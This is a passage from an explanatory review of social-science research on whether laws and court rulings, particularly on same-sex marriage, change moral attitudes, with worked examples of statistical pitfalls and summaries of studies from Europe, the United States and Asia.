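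The projection can mislead if it assumes the wrong shape for the trend. Suppose acceptance in five yearly polls is 40, 41, 43, 46 and 50 per cent, then a law passes and the next poll finds 55. The best straight line through the first five polls predicts 51.5, so the law appears to have added 3.5 points. But the yearly gains had been 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, so a gain of 5 continues the existing pattern. New attitudes often spread slowly at first and then quickly, and legislators tend to act while they are spreading quickly. That is a problem for the test of naturalisation that Barclay and Flores describe, in which a faster rise after the law counts as evidence that the law helped.

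Other events may coincide with a change in the law and affect attitudes too. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, raise this objection to every design that relies on a legal change, because legislation often coincides with heavier media debate. If attitudes jump in the month of a marriage ruling, the cause could be the ruling itself or a month of news coverage of weddings. Whether that coverage counts as part of the law's message is partly a matter of definition, but a legislature that passed the same law with little publicity should not expect the same jump.

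### Laws that arrive at different times

American states adopted same-sex marriage over eleven years, from Massachusetts in 2004 to the national ruling in 2015. The staggered timing was useful to researchers because an unrelated event is unlikely to follow the same timetable through dozens of states. Most of them estimated the law's effect with the regression above. Econometricians have since shown that this regression can produce badly wrong estimates when a law's effect differs between places or changes over time.

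For example, in two imaginary states, A and B, acceptance would stay at 50 per cent without the law. State A passes the law in year 1 and state B in year 2. In each state, the law raises acceptance by 2 points in its first year and by another 5 in its second.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 1) | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| State B (law from year 2) | 50% | 50% | 52% |

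Between year 0 and year 1, A gains 2 points and B gains none, so the effect is correctly estimated as 2. Between year 1 and year 2, B adopts the law and gains 2 points. The regression also uses A as a comparison for B, because A's legal status does not change that year. But A gains 5 points as its own law continues to raise acceptance, so B's law appears to have an effect of 2 − 5 = −3. The regression weights the two comparisons equally in this example, so its overall estimate is −0.5, a slight fall in acceptance, even though the law raised acceptance wherever it was in force.

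Econometricians call the comparison of a late adopter with an early one "forbidden". It distorts the estimate if the law's effect grows over time, because attitudes in the early adopter are still changing in response to its own law when the late one adopts. Allport expected this kind of gradual effect, with attitudes following changed conduct over years. The problem does not arise if the whole effect arrives at once and then stays the same. Newer methods avoid it by comparing each adopter only with places that have not yet passed the law.

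Badgett and colleagues note that the vast majority of the marriage studies they reviewed were published before these corrections. The few that have used the newer methods appear to reach the same findings with them, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence about the studies that nobody has redone. An older estimate may still be right, and it deserves more trust if the researchers also showed how the effect developed year by year or studied only one state's law.

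### Views that people learn to hide

All these methods depend on people telling pollsters the truth. Suppose a pollster rings Ellen after the fireworks ban and asks whether letting off rockets is wrong. She still sees nothing wrong with it, but she now thinks most people do, and she doesn't want to sound like a bad neighbour, so she says yes. The survey records a change in her personal attitude, when only her belief about what other people think has changed.

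Difference-in-differences does not remove this error, because the pressure to give the approved answer is greatest where the law passed. In the worked example, if four in every hundred people in the adopting states had begun to hide their disapproval of the minority, that would account for the whole 4 points. A law may also lead people to admit tolerant views they had long kept to themselves, as some white Southerners might have done in Nadler's example.

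Researchers can make it easier for people to answer honestly. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would not want a gay neighbour". Respondents say how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. The margin of error is much larger than with a direct question. Other researchers measure private behaviour, such as internet searches for homophobic words, though these searches may come from a small and unusual part of the population.

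### The rival explanation: some arguments persuade more people

If attitudes were already shifting before a law, something other than the law was shifting them. Moral argument theory tries to explain such shifts. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) divides moral arguments into two types. "Individualising" arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, which the theory assumes matter to nearly everyone. "Binding" arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, which matter mainly to moral conservatives. Because people occasionally change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side, opinion should drift over time towards the side with the "argument advantage", meaning the better individualising arguments.

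Conservatives drift the same way, but more slowly, even though they find both types of argument equally persuasive. In a hypothetical town of 400 liberals and 400 conservatives, half of each group accepts gay relationships. Everybody hears one argument from a random neighbour, so in each group about 100 opponents hear an argument for acceptance and 100 supporters hear one against. An argument for acceptance persuades 20 per cent of the opponents who hear it. An argument against persuades 20 per cent of the conservative supporters who hear it, but only 10 per cent of the liberal ones.

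Twenty liberals move towards acceptance and 10 move away, so the number who accept rises from 200 to 210. Twenty conservatives move each way, so the number of conservatives who accept stays the same. But 410 of the town's 800 people now favour acceptance, so in the next round conservatives hear slightly more arguments for it than against, and on balance one of them moves towards acceptance. Liberals keep moving, and conservatives keep following them. The process can start without a law, war or recession, and the arguments stay the same throughout.

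The theory implies that moral opinion should change in similar ways across countries, since a good argument about harm is much the same in one as in another. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) tested this in *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* with polls from the United States and the United Kingdom. On 27 moral issues polled over time in both countries, opinion changed in almost the same way over the past half-century. Acceptance of homosexuality rose quickly in both, acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly, and acceptance of the death penalty fell.

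Acceptance of the death penalty fell in both Britain and the United States, even though the British Parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s while most American states kept or restored the death penalty. This shared decline is hard to explain if national laws are the main influence on moral opinion.

Strimling and colleagues then tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies. To measure argument advantage, they asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of an issue, regardless of their own position. The correlation between argument advantage and the direction and speed of opinion change was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is impressive for a theory that considers only argument advantage, but it leaves more than half of the variation between issues unexplained.

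One prediction clearly failed. The individualising arguments favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this has fallen. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration may have made people worry about its economic and social consequences. Their data contain another exception, which they do not discuss. In the 35 societies with figures, acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, although the individualising arguments are against it.

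The theory also has a cause-and-effect problem, because the researchers measured argument advantages after most of the change had happened. One of their fairness arguments is that "we should not deny someone his or her rights". A law that grants a right might make that argument seem more applicable, so the law could have produced part of the argument advantage. Strimling and colleagues assume that the advantages are roughly stable over time, and cite steady opinion trends in America as indirect support.

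None of this rules out an effect of law. A correlation across 33 issues is much too coarse to detect whether one statute added 4 points to acceptance in one country. But the theory does offer an explanation for the trends that a study must subtract to isolate a law's effect. In the worked example, it could account for the 6 points that both groups of states gained. It could also account for the adopters' extra 3, because Strimling and colleagues found that opinion moves faster in more morally liberal societies. If the same is true of states, those that adopt liberal laws first will usually have been changing faster already, so their trends will rarely be parallel to those of other states.

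### Experiments

Legislatures do not assign laws at random, and the closest that real legal systems come is randomly assigning judges to cases in some courts. Experimenters, however, can randomly assign rules in laboratory games. Requiring a minimum contribution to a common pot can change what players give even when the penalty is too weak to deter anyone, and the change can outlast the rule. But such rules are very different from a criminal statute, and these games mostly measure behaviour. To study moral judgement, researchers have more often varied what they tell people about the law.

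In a study published in 1964, Walker and Argyle asked people whether attempted suicide was morally wrong and whether it was legal, a few months after the British government had abolished the crime. Bilz and Nadler report that people who knew about the change judged attempted suicide no more leniently than people who did not. But people were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Walker and Argyle then ran an experiment in which they told participants that acts such as littering, being drunk in public and carelessly injuring somebody with a brick either were or were not crimes. They again found no effect on personal moral attitudes. Bilz and Nadler advise against making much of this result, because the samples were small and a line of text about the law is a weak treatment.

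Three years later Berkowitz and Walker found an effect. They asked students to rate the morality of acts such as public drunkenness, borrowing money to bet and failing to stop a suicide, and later to rate them again. In between, one group learned that each act was now legal or now illegal. Another group learned that more than 80 per cent of their peers strongly agreed, or strongly disagreed, that it was immoral. A third group only reconsidered their ratings. Students' personal moral judgements moved towards the law, but peer opinion had a larger effect.

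The students may have been answering politely. A student who has just rated drunkenness as fairly harmless and then hears from the experimenter that it is now illegal can easily guess the purpose of the second rating. Ellen's problem with the pollster is worse here because the students gave both answers to the same people.

Lane and colleagues got round this problem by using real laws. Many laws set a threshold, such as the minimum age of 18 for buying alcohol in Britain. Nobody thinks alcohol becomes much safer for a teenager between 17 years 11 months and 18 years 1 month, so without the law, people should judge a shopkeeper who sells to either in almost the same way. If approval drops sharply at exactly 18, the law is probably the reason. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an act on one side of an existing legal limit or the other, though they did not randomly assign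 the laws themselves. Since nobody saw both versions, participants would have found it hard to guess the study's purpose.

*Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) covers about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China, and concludes that laws can influence social norms. An earlier working paper version (2021) gives detailed figures for Britain and China. In its main experiment, 1,248 British participants read short stories about five kinds of behaviour, mixed with ten others as a distraction. Most of them rated how socially appropriate each act was and could win £30 if their rating matched the most common one. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed, so these ratings measured perceived norms. Another 342 people gave their own opinions without a reward.

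Ratings ran from +1 (very appropriate) to −1 (very inappropriate). The drops at the legal limit varied between the British samples:

| Act | Just legal | Just illegal | Drop in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Sex near the age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | Just under €10,000 | Just over €10,000 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
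| Driving after drinking (blood alcohol) | 0.079% | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

A drop of 1 equals one and a half steps on the four-point scale participants used, which is large for a difference of two months or a few banknotes. The results for driving were weaker, and among students the drop for speeding was not statistically significant. Personal opinions showed much the same pattern as perceived norms. Among 248 students in China, the law had its strongest effects on undeclared cash and speeding, and no significant effect on drink driving.

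Participants might have used the legal limit as a focal point to match one another and earn the reward, like McAdams's drivers at the crossroads, and called everything illegal inappropriate whatever they believed. To check for this, the researchers asked some participants to guess the answers of people who had earlier given their own opinions for no reward, and the drops were similar. The researchers also added fake limits to the stories, such as a petition stating that driving at up to 75 mph was appropriate and anything faster was not. The fake limit made no significant difference in seven of ten tests. In one, on drink driving, its effect was about as large as the legal limit's, so that result is hard to attribute to the law.

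How much this shows about moral attitudes depends on why approval drops. In each story, the person knows the limit and can check which side of it they are on. Lane and colleagues argue that someone who breaks the law anyway reveals something about their character, and a further experiment with 2,767 people supports this. Participants thought a person just over a legal limit was generally less likely to keep a promise or hand back excess change. But a person could think badly of a shopkeeper who flouts the law and still believe a beer does a 17-year-old no harm. The threshold design doesn't show whether Parliament led anyone to think teenage drinking is wrong by setting the age at 18.

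The design may also miss some of the law's influence. Lane and colleagues point out that people may think 74 mph acceptable when the limit is 70, but not when it is 65. Lowering the limit would then change the norm at speeds well away from the threshold, which their test does not cover. Many of the laws that matter most to this debate, such as those on same-sex marriage, have no such threshold.

*Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four experiments that come closer to assigning laws at random. The 1,053 participants, recruited in Canada, read about acts such as burning a flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping trolley in fictitious countries, and were told whether each act was illegal there. They then rated how wrong it was, a measure of personal moral judgement. They judged the same act more harshly when it was illegal, even if the person had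 broken the law by accident, so a dislike of deliberate lawbreakers cannot be the whole explanation.

The effect also appeared when the law came from a totalitarian government in which citizens had no say. Such a law doesn't show what the majority thinks, which suggests that laws don't persuade people only by revealing majority opinion. But when participants also learned that local residents disagreed with the law, its effect was no longer significant. This is consistent with the 1967 finding that peer opinion moved people further than legality did.

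Experiments that use invented countries avoid the campaigns and party loyalties that confuse studies of real laws, but they also exclude most of what might stop a real law from changing attitudes. A participant has no friends there who hunt deer and no reason to feel that the country's parliament is insulting people like her. The experimenter makes sure she knows the law, whereas most people never hear of most real laws. She also answers within minutes of reading about it, so her answer doesn't show what she will think a year later or whether she will behave differently.

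Studies of real behaviour can show that a law changed what people did without showing whether it changed their attitudes. When four Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, turnout fell, even though the fine for not voting had mostly been less than a dollar. Fear of such a small fine can hardly explain the drop. But Funk, who studied the change, had no measure of norms or attitudes, so we can't tell whether people stopped believing they ought to vote or only stopped expecting their neighbours to mind if they didn't.

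## Did same-sex marriage laws reduce prejudice?

Researchers who study same-sex marriage have surveys of attitudes, which Funk lacked. Denmark created registered partnerships for same-sex couples in 1989, the Netherlands opened marriage to them in 2001, and Massachusetts became the first American state to do so in 2004. By the end of 2023, according to Badgett and colleagues, 34 countries allowed same-sex couples to marry. Pollsters in many of these places had already been asking people their views on gay people for years, so researchers can often compare attitudes after the law with the trend before it.

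The rise in acceptance is also the main obstacle to measuring the laws' effect. In 2010 most American adults opposed same-sex marriage, and by 2021 more than 70 per cent supported it. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld compared this shift with other changes in opinion tracked by two long-running American surveys and found none that was larger or faster. Acceptance would have risen after almost any law passed in those years, whether or not the law helped.

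### A million visitors to a website

The best-known American study is by the psychologists Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues. They used about a million responses from Project Implicit, a website where visitors can test their own biases, to track anti-gay bias in each state over 12 years. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), bias was stable or already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and afterwards it fell at roughly double the earlier rate.

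The researchers measured two kinds of bias. Explicit bias is the feelings people report. Implicit bias is measured with a sorting task, in which visitors press one key for "gay" and "good" and another for "straight" and "bad", then repeat the task with the pairings swapped. Being slower when "gay" shares a key with "good" counts as bias. Psychologists disagree about how much this reveals about a person's attitudes, but it is harder to fake than a survey answer. Both kinds of bias fell faster after legalisation, so visitors are unlikely to have merely learned to hide their views, as Ellen did with the pollster.

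These visitors were not a random sample, however. Some people visit the site out of curiosity about their own prejudices, and others because a teacher tells them to. If a marriage law drew a more tolerant group to the test, average bias would fall without anyone changing their mind, and even a million responses would not correct the error. Ofosu and colleagues therefore also used the American National Election Studies, a survey designed to represent American voters. According to the news site Inverse, that sample included 10,870 people, an average of about 217 per state for the whole period, which is too few to follow any one state's trend closely.

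The timing of the decline in bias is harder to deal with. *Implicit Bias Against Lesbians, Gays Decreasing Across Demographic Groups*, published by the University of Virginia in 2015, describes research by the psychologist Erin Westgate, who found that the decline seemed to be accelerating. If so, bias would have fallen faster in the later years even without the laws, and comparing each state with its own past can't rule this out. Hehman himself said there was some evidence that the laws had caused the change, but that the effect might run in both directions.

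Fifteen states had not legalised same-sex marriage by June 2015, when the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Anti-gay bias rose in those states immediately after the ruling, which an accelerating national decline could not explain. Hehman suggests that support there had not yet reached the point at which most people would accept the decision. That may be right, but the ruling reached all 15 states on the same day, and they were among the most conservative in the country. Anything else that angered conservatives in late 2015 would have affected the same states at the same time.

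Massachusetts, one of the states where bias fell faster, legalised same-sex marriage because its own highest court ordered it, so the difference between the two groups of states was not whether legislators or judges made the decision. People in the other 15 states may have reacted differently because they saw the decision as coming from outside.

### The same people, interviewed again

Flores and Barclay dealt better with the problem of changing samples by using a panel, in which pollsters interview the same people more than once. Someone who moves to a more tolerant state between interviews is then not mistaken for someone who has changed their mind. The interviews took place before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 decisions on same-sex marriage, one of which required the federal government to recognise marriages performed in states that allowed them. Several states legalised same-sex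 marriage at around the same time. Respondents answered questions about marriage and rated how warmly they felt towards lesbians and gay men.

Anti-gay attitudes fell most among residents of states that had just introduced same-sex marriage. Flores and Barclay found little sign of backlash or polarisation. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) states more cautiously that a new policy supporting a minority leads to greater approval of the group, "or at least less opposition".

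According to the magazine GayCalgary, the study found that 47 per cent of initially opposed residents changed their minds in states that legalised same-sex marriage between November 2012 and July 2013. Opponents in other states were changing their minds too, so only the difference between the two rates could be the law's effect.

Some of those converts may not have changed their minds. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 firmly oppose same-sex marriage, 40 firmly support it and 40 are so torn that they answer at random. At the first interview, about 20 of the torn people say they are opposed, which makes 40 opponents. At the second, about 10 of those 20 say they are in favour, so a quarter of the original opponents appear to have changed their minds. About 10 others switch the opposite way, so overall support does not change.

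The panel can't separate the effect of a law from the effect of the campaign for it either. Voters in Washington state approved same-sex marriage in a referendum in November 2012, after months of advertising and door-to-door canvassing. Some of them may have warmed to gay people because of a conversation during the campaign, and would have done so even if the measure had lost.

### Thirty-two European countries

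Aksoy and colleagues had the advantage of random samples, using European Social Survey interviews with more than 325,000 adults in 32 countries between 2002 and 2016. They studied laws that give same-sex couples marriage, a registered partnership or a civil union. They measured attitudes by respondents' agreement that gay people should be free to live as they choose.

Their estimate of the law's effect depends enormously on what they allow for.

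| What the comparison allows for | Extra agreement where the law exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 points |
| Personal characteristics, national income and other gay rights laws | 9.8 points |
| All of these, plus lasting differences between countries, changes common to all of them, and each country's own trend | 3.5 points |

The first row in effect compares Sweden with Russia, where attitudes differ for many reasons besides partnership law. The second is closer to earlier European studies, which compared people of similar age, education and religion in different countries. Only the third uses the timing of changes in a country's law. If the third is right, estimates of the first two kinds are roughly three to ten times too large, and most of the apparent effect of these laws arises because tolerant countries were more likely to pass them.

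A gain of 3.5 percentage points would raise agreement from about 69 per cent to a little over 72. The result is statistically significant. It holds both when Aksoy and colleagues drop the countries that never passed such a law and when they keep only the 13 places that passed one during the study (counting the four nations of the United Kingdom separately).

The result does not hold without controls for each country's own trend, but that isn't necessarily a fault, because a simple difference-in-differences comparison can miss a real effect. Suppose acceptance in a country is 70, 71 and 72 per cent in the three years before a law, and 76, 77 and 78 per cent in the three years after. In a country without the law, it is 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70 per cent over the same six years. The three-year average rises by 6 points in both countries, so the simple comparison finds no effect. But acceptance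 in the first country had been rising by 1 point a year before it jumped by 4, which suggests that the law added 3. Allowing for separate trends recovers those 3 points, provided that acceptance in each country would have kept rising in a straight line without the law.

Aksoy and colleagues can't fully confirm that agreement would have followed the same trend in countries with and without the law if the law had not passed. In their period-by-period estimates, agreement two periods before the law already differs significantly from its level in the comparison periods. Whether their tests point to unequal trends before the law depends on which early periods they leave out. They acknowledge that they lack "airtight causal identification".

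Their check on unrelated attitudes is more reassuring. If countries were simply becoming more liberal when they recognised same-sex couples, people should also have become friendlier to immigrants. They did not become noticeably more likely to say that immigration enriches cultural life, or less likely to say that immigrants cause crime. They also didn't become more supportive of laws against ethnic discrimination at work. The one exception was a borderline result on whether a country is better off if everyone shares the same values. So a general liberal mood can't easily explain the 3.5 points. A gay rights campaign could, since it would change opinions about gay people but not about immigrants.

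The gains were fairly widespread. People living with a partner started out more hostile than single people, and their attitudes improved more. The effect was larger in countries with less equality between men and women, and within those countries it was larger among conservative groups such as religious and rural people. Polarisation would normally have hardened conservatives' opposition. Their attitudes may have improved more simply because more of them were hostile to begin with.

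### Marriage or partnership?

Aksoy and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of marriage and partnership laws separately, but they had too few legal changes to do it. There is reason to expect different effects if people take a message from the law, because marriage and partnership can convey rather different messages. In France, a mayor or deputy conducts marriages at the town hall, while couples who wanted the civil partnership introduced in 1999 had to register it with a court clerk, with no ceremony.

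Abou-Chadi and Finnigan (2019), in *Rights for Same-Sex Couples and Public Attitudes Toward Gays and Lesbians*, argue that marriage laws should improve attitudes more than partnership laws do. In their view, a partnership law marks gay couples out as a separate group and gives that group new benefits, while a marriage law gives them access to something everyone else already has. This makes gay and straight couples seem more alike and sends an unambiguously positive message. Their European evidence links equal marriage to greater acceptance.

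Other studies agree about marriage laws but are less consistent about partnership laws. Carpenter (2017), in *Relationship Recognition for Same-Sex Couples and Attitudes Toward LGBT People*, used European Gallup polls from 2007 to 2016 and found that attitudes improved after both kinds of law, with firmer results for marriage. Carpenter is also one of Aksoy's co-authors, so the paper adds new data but is not fully independent of Aksoy's work. The cross-national study *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* found that partnership laws changed attitudes only among people who were already generally supportive, which is hard to reconcile with Aksoy's finding of larger gains among conservatives.

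Marriage and partnership laws are also hard to compare because many countries, including the Netherlands, introduced partnership first. The Netherlands began registering partnerships in 1998 and legalized same-sex marriage in 2001. By the time a country legalizes same-sex marriage, its residents have usually had some years to get used to gay couples having legal rights. A marriage law might reduce prejudice more than a partnership law because marriage means more, or because people had already got used to partnerships. It might also only appear more effective because opinion changes faster anyway in countries that legalize same-sex marriage.

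If legal recognition can improve attitudes towards gay people, criminalisation should be able to worsen them. Kenny and Patel, whose work Aksoy and colleagues summarise, looked at countries that made homosexuality illegal. After these laws, people were significantly more likely to say that they would not want a gay neighbour and less likely to call homosexuality justifiable. Governments have often spent months denouncing gay people before they introduce a ban, so here too the change may be due to the campaign around the law rather than the law itself.

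### Hate crimes, searches and seminaries

People may answer surveys politely rather than truthfully, so some researchers have looked for signs of prejudice in behavior. Badgett and colleagues review several such studies from the United States.

The most serious of these outcomes is hate crime. Nikolaou used state records from 1998 to 2019 and found that crimes motivated by sexual orientation fell significantly after a state legalised same-sex marriage, especially crimes against gay men. The result holds under newer statistical methods designed for laws that states adopt at different times. If legalisation also made victims more willing to go to the police, the recorded fall may well understate the real one. Pettis and colleagues studied 2000 to 2015 and found a drop only in the quarter immediately after legalisation. The people who commit such crimes are a tiny and unusual minority, so a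 fall in their violence would matter a great deal to gay people but wouldn't tell us much about the average voter.

Sansone used Google data from 2004 to 2016 and found that searches for homophobic terms became relatively less common where same-sex marriage was legal. The terms included an anti-gay slur and "Leviticus", the book of the Bible that opponents of homosexuality often quote. Searches for "Leviticus" could have fallen because people stopped arguing about same-sex marriage once the issue was settled, rather than because they became less prejudiced.

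Seror and Ticku link legal same-sex marriage to a 15 per cent fall in enrolment at Catholic seminaries. They think that some gay men had been drawn to the priesthood because a vow of celibacy spared them awkward questions, and that marriage laws made them more willing to live openly. If so, the fall is evidence about what gay men expected from other people. These men may have been right that their neighbours had become more tolerant, or the prospect of marriage may have been enough by itself.

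Results about work and money are mixed. Sansone found that people in same-sex couples became more likely to have a job after legalisation, possibly because employers discriminated less. Hansen and colleagues used similar methods but found no change for men and shorter working hours for women, particularly the lower earner in a couple. Hagendorff and colleagues found that lenders turned down same-sex mortgage applicants more often, relative to other couples, after legalisation. They attribute this to loan officers relying more on impressions of how stable a couple's relationship was, rather than to backlash. None of these outcomes measures prejudice alone, since marriage also changes a couple's taxes, health insurance and plans.

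Newspaper coverage is the clearest exception to the favourable pattern. Manning and Masella found that both pro-gay and anti-gay coverage increased when a state began to offer same-sex marriage, and that anti-gay coverage increased more. This may reflect a backlash among editors and writers, or it may be because reporters covering a new law ask its opponents for comment.

Badgett and colleagues suggest that others repeat the older analyses with the newer methods, which Pettis and colleagues, for example, did not use. Until somebody does, it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the older estimates.

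### India, Taiwan, Thailand and Singapore

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Europe and the United States. *Decriminalizing same-sex relationships and its impact on social media discussions in Asia* (Jaidka, Verma and Chen, 2026) covers four places with quite different laws and politics. Only Taiwan's 2019 reform was a marriage law that took effect at once. India ended its criminal ban on gay sex in 2018. Singapore did the same in 2022, but its parliament also backed constitutional amendments to protect the existing definition of marriage, so people could have taken conflicting messages from the changes. The event studied in Thailand was a 2022 announcement that same-sex marriage would become legal later.

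One study collected 136,255 Facebook posts by news outlets and 65,969 Instagram captions on LGBTQ+ topics, and used an interrupted time series to compare the 100 days before each reform with the 100 days after. A Google program scored each post for "toxicity", such as insults, threats and slurs. The study also used 46,200 Gallup interviews that asked people whether their area was safe for gay men and lesbians, which measures a perceived norm rather than a personal attitude.

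| | Toxicity on Instagram | Toxicity in news outlets' Facebook posts | Share calling their area safe (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Rose, and kept rising | No clear change | Rose in all age groups |
| Taiwan | Fell, and kept falling | No clear change | Rose among over-35s |
| Thailand | No immediate change, then a downward trend | Fell | No rise in any age group |
| Singapore | Fell | No clear change | Rose among under-35s |

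Across the four reforms, the average effect on toxicity on Instagram was close to zero, at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of about 0.02 either way. An average of four such different reforms may not mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that legal change reliably makes people more civil.

India is the obvious case for a backlash, since toxicity there showed a statistically clear overall rise. But when Jaidka and colleagues followed the same accounts over time, toxicity fell. The overall rise must therefore have come at least partly from a change in who was posting. Perhaps people who had never mentioned the subject joined in after the ruling, and some of them were abusive. In Taiwan, toxicity fell overall but rose within accounts, so the overall fall is no firmer evidence of reduced prejudice than India's overall rise is of a backlash.

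A worse problem with the toxicity score is that the program tends to treat the words "gay" and "queer" as signs of abuse. If thousands of Indians celebrated the end of the ban by calling themselves gay in public for the first time, the program could have scored some of their posts as toxic. Jaidka and colleagues acknowledge this bias and try to limit it by looking only at posts on LGBTQ+ topics and at changes in the score over time. That helps if people used the words as often after the reform as before, which seems unlikely.

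Their measures of moral language are more consistent. Appeals to loyalty and authority, which Strimling and colleagues call binding arguments, became less common within accounts in all four places. People might have stopped seeing gay relationships as a threat to the group. They might equally have stopped arguing that people should obey the law once the law no longer supported their position.

The paper's abstract links the improvements particularly to places with greater freedom of expression, but in its regressions, toxicity fell less after reform where freedom and equality were higher. Four places are too few to put much trust in either pattern.

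The Gallup results also conflict with each other. Simple before-and-after comparisons give the rises in the table, including large ones of 16 to 21 points in India. A regression that pools the four places and allows for trends over time instead estimates a fall in perceived safety. The estimate is −11.5 for an answer that can only be 0 or 1, so it can't be a change in the share of people who feel their area is safe. Singapore's parliament voted for repeal only at the end of November 2022, and the survey data stop that year, which leaves very little time after the vote to detect an effect.

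The posts also may not have come from the countries being studied. Jaidka and colleagues could not search by location, so they searched for country names, and about three-quarters of the Instagram captions were in English. A student in London who wrote about India would count as part of the Indian discussion. The study is a useful record of how people talked online about these reforms for a few months, but it is poor evidence of whether people in India or Thailand came to think better of gay people.

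### How large is the effect?

The European estimate of 3.5 percentage points is the best single figure available, because it comes from random samples in many countries and allows for trends. It could still be too high. As the example in Section 3 showed, comparing late adopters with early ones gives too low an estimate if a law's effect grows over time. If the effect fades, the estimate is too high. Suppose a law's effect is 4 points in its first year but only 1 point in its second. State A passes the law in year 1 and state B in year 2, and nothing else changes. Between those years, B rises 4 points and A falls 3, so comparing them gives an estimate of 7 points.

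| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 1) | 50% | 54% | 51% |
| State B (law from year 2) | 50% | 50% | 54% |

In year 1, the comparison correctly gives an effect of 4 points. In year 2, B gains 4 points while A loses 3, so the law's effect appears to be 7. The standard regression averages the two estimates to get 5.5, which is larger than the law's actual effect in either place in any year.

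Aksoy and colleagues seem to find such fading. In their period-by-period estimates, the improvement appears within two years of the law and then disappears, perhaps because people stopped paying attention. These estimates are imprecise, and the sample includes 12 countries that never passed such a law and provide a sound comparison, so the distortion is probably much smaller than in the example. But it would make 3.5 points an overestimate.

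Ofosu and colleagues describe a different path, in which the rate of change doubles, so the gain starts small and grows every year. Agreement in the European survey rose by about 10 points in 14 years, or 0.7 points a year. If a law doubled that rate, it would take about five years to add 3.5 points, and by then, on Aksoy's evidence, the gain might already have disappeared. The two studies used different measures on different continents, so both could be right, but their results should not be combined as evidence of the same effect.

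Aksoy and colleagues calculate that the laws, with an effect of 3.5 points, can explain 35 per cent of the 10-point rise in Europe. That share would apply to a typical country that passed a law during the study, but only 13 of the 35 places in the data did so, counting the United Kingdom as four. Some of the others, such as Denmark, already had a law, and some, such as Poland, never got one. If each place counts equally, a 3.5-point effect in 13 of them raises the overall average by 1.3 points, or about 13 per cent of the rise.

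Legalisation would probably explain only a modest share of the change in American attitudes as well. Support for same-sex marriage there rose by more than 20 points between 2010 and 2021, so an effect of 3.5 points would account for at most about a sixth of the rise. This comparison is rough because the 3.5-point figure comes from Europeans' views on how gay people should live, whereas the American figure measures support for a policy.

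An effect this small is easy to miss because it is well within the 6-point margin of error in the previous section's worked example. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies. A small gain in most places could also coexist with real hostility in a few, as Ofosu and colleagues found in the 15 states that had the law imposed on them.

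## Do court rulings change minds?

Bilz and Nadler expected court rulings to persuade people less than statutes or referendums do. Ofosu and colleagues found that anti-gay bias rose in the 15 states bound by the 2015 marriage ruling, which seems to support that expectation. But rulings are easier to study than most statutes. The US Supreme Court usually announces its biggest decisions in June, so pollsters can interview people just before and just after. In the lower federal courts, cases are assigned to judges largely at random, and which judges hear a case affects who wins.

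### The marriage ruling of 2015

The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck report two studies of the marriage ruling in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). They ran the first, an experiment, before the Court had decided. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, more than 1,600 people read one of two versions of an article about the case. One version said that the Court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage, and the other said that it would probably rule against it. People who read the favourable forecast thought that more Americans supported gay marriage, and were themselves more supportive of gay marriage and gay people.

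For the second study, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. After the ruling, people thought more Americans supported gay marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in separate data from people who had each answered only once. They needed this check because people who answer the same questions five times may repeat themselves to seem consistent, which could hide a real change of mind.

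The researchers also write in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that perceived support rose sharply right after the ruling, among both liberals and conservatives. They say the rise was twice as large as the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years. They can hardly mean this literally, since personal support had grown by about 20 points in that time and perceived support can't have jumped by 40 in a few weeks. They may have been comparing the rise with the growth in an average year.

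One possible reason personal attitudes changed in the experiment but not after the real ruling is that the experiment compared two opposite forecasts, while many people already expected the real ruling. For example, if the favourable article left readers 80 per cent sure of a ruling for gay marriage and the unfavourable one left them 30 per cent sure, the gap would be 50 points. If the public was already 75 per cent sure in early June, the actual decision would have raised its confidence by only 25 points. An effect of 2 points on attitudes in the experiment would then become 1 point in the survey, which is easy to miss.

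That can't be the whole explanation, because perceived norms should have shrunk in the same way, but they rose sharply. The experiment's participants also answered soon after reading the article, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Outside the experiment, people heard from both supporters and opponents of the ruling. They also saw the celebrations, and may have learned more about public opinion from those than from the decision.

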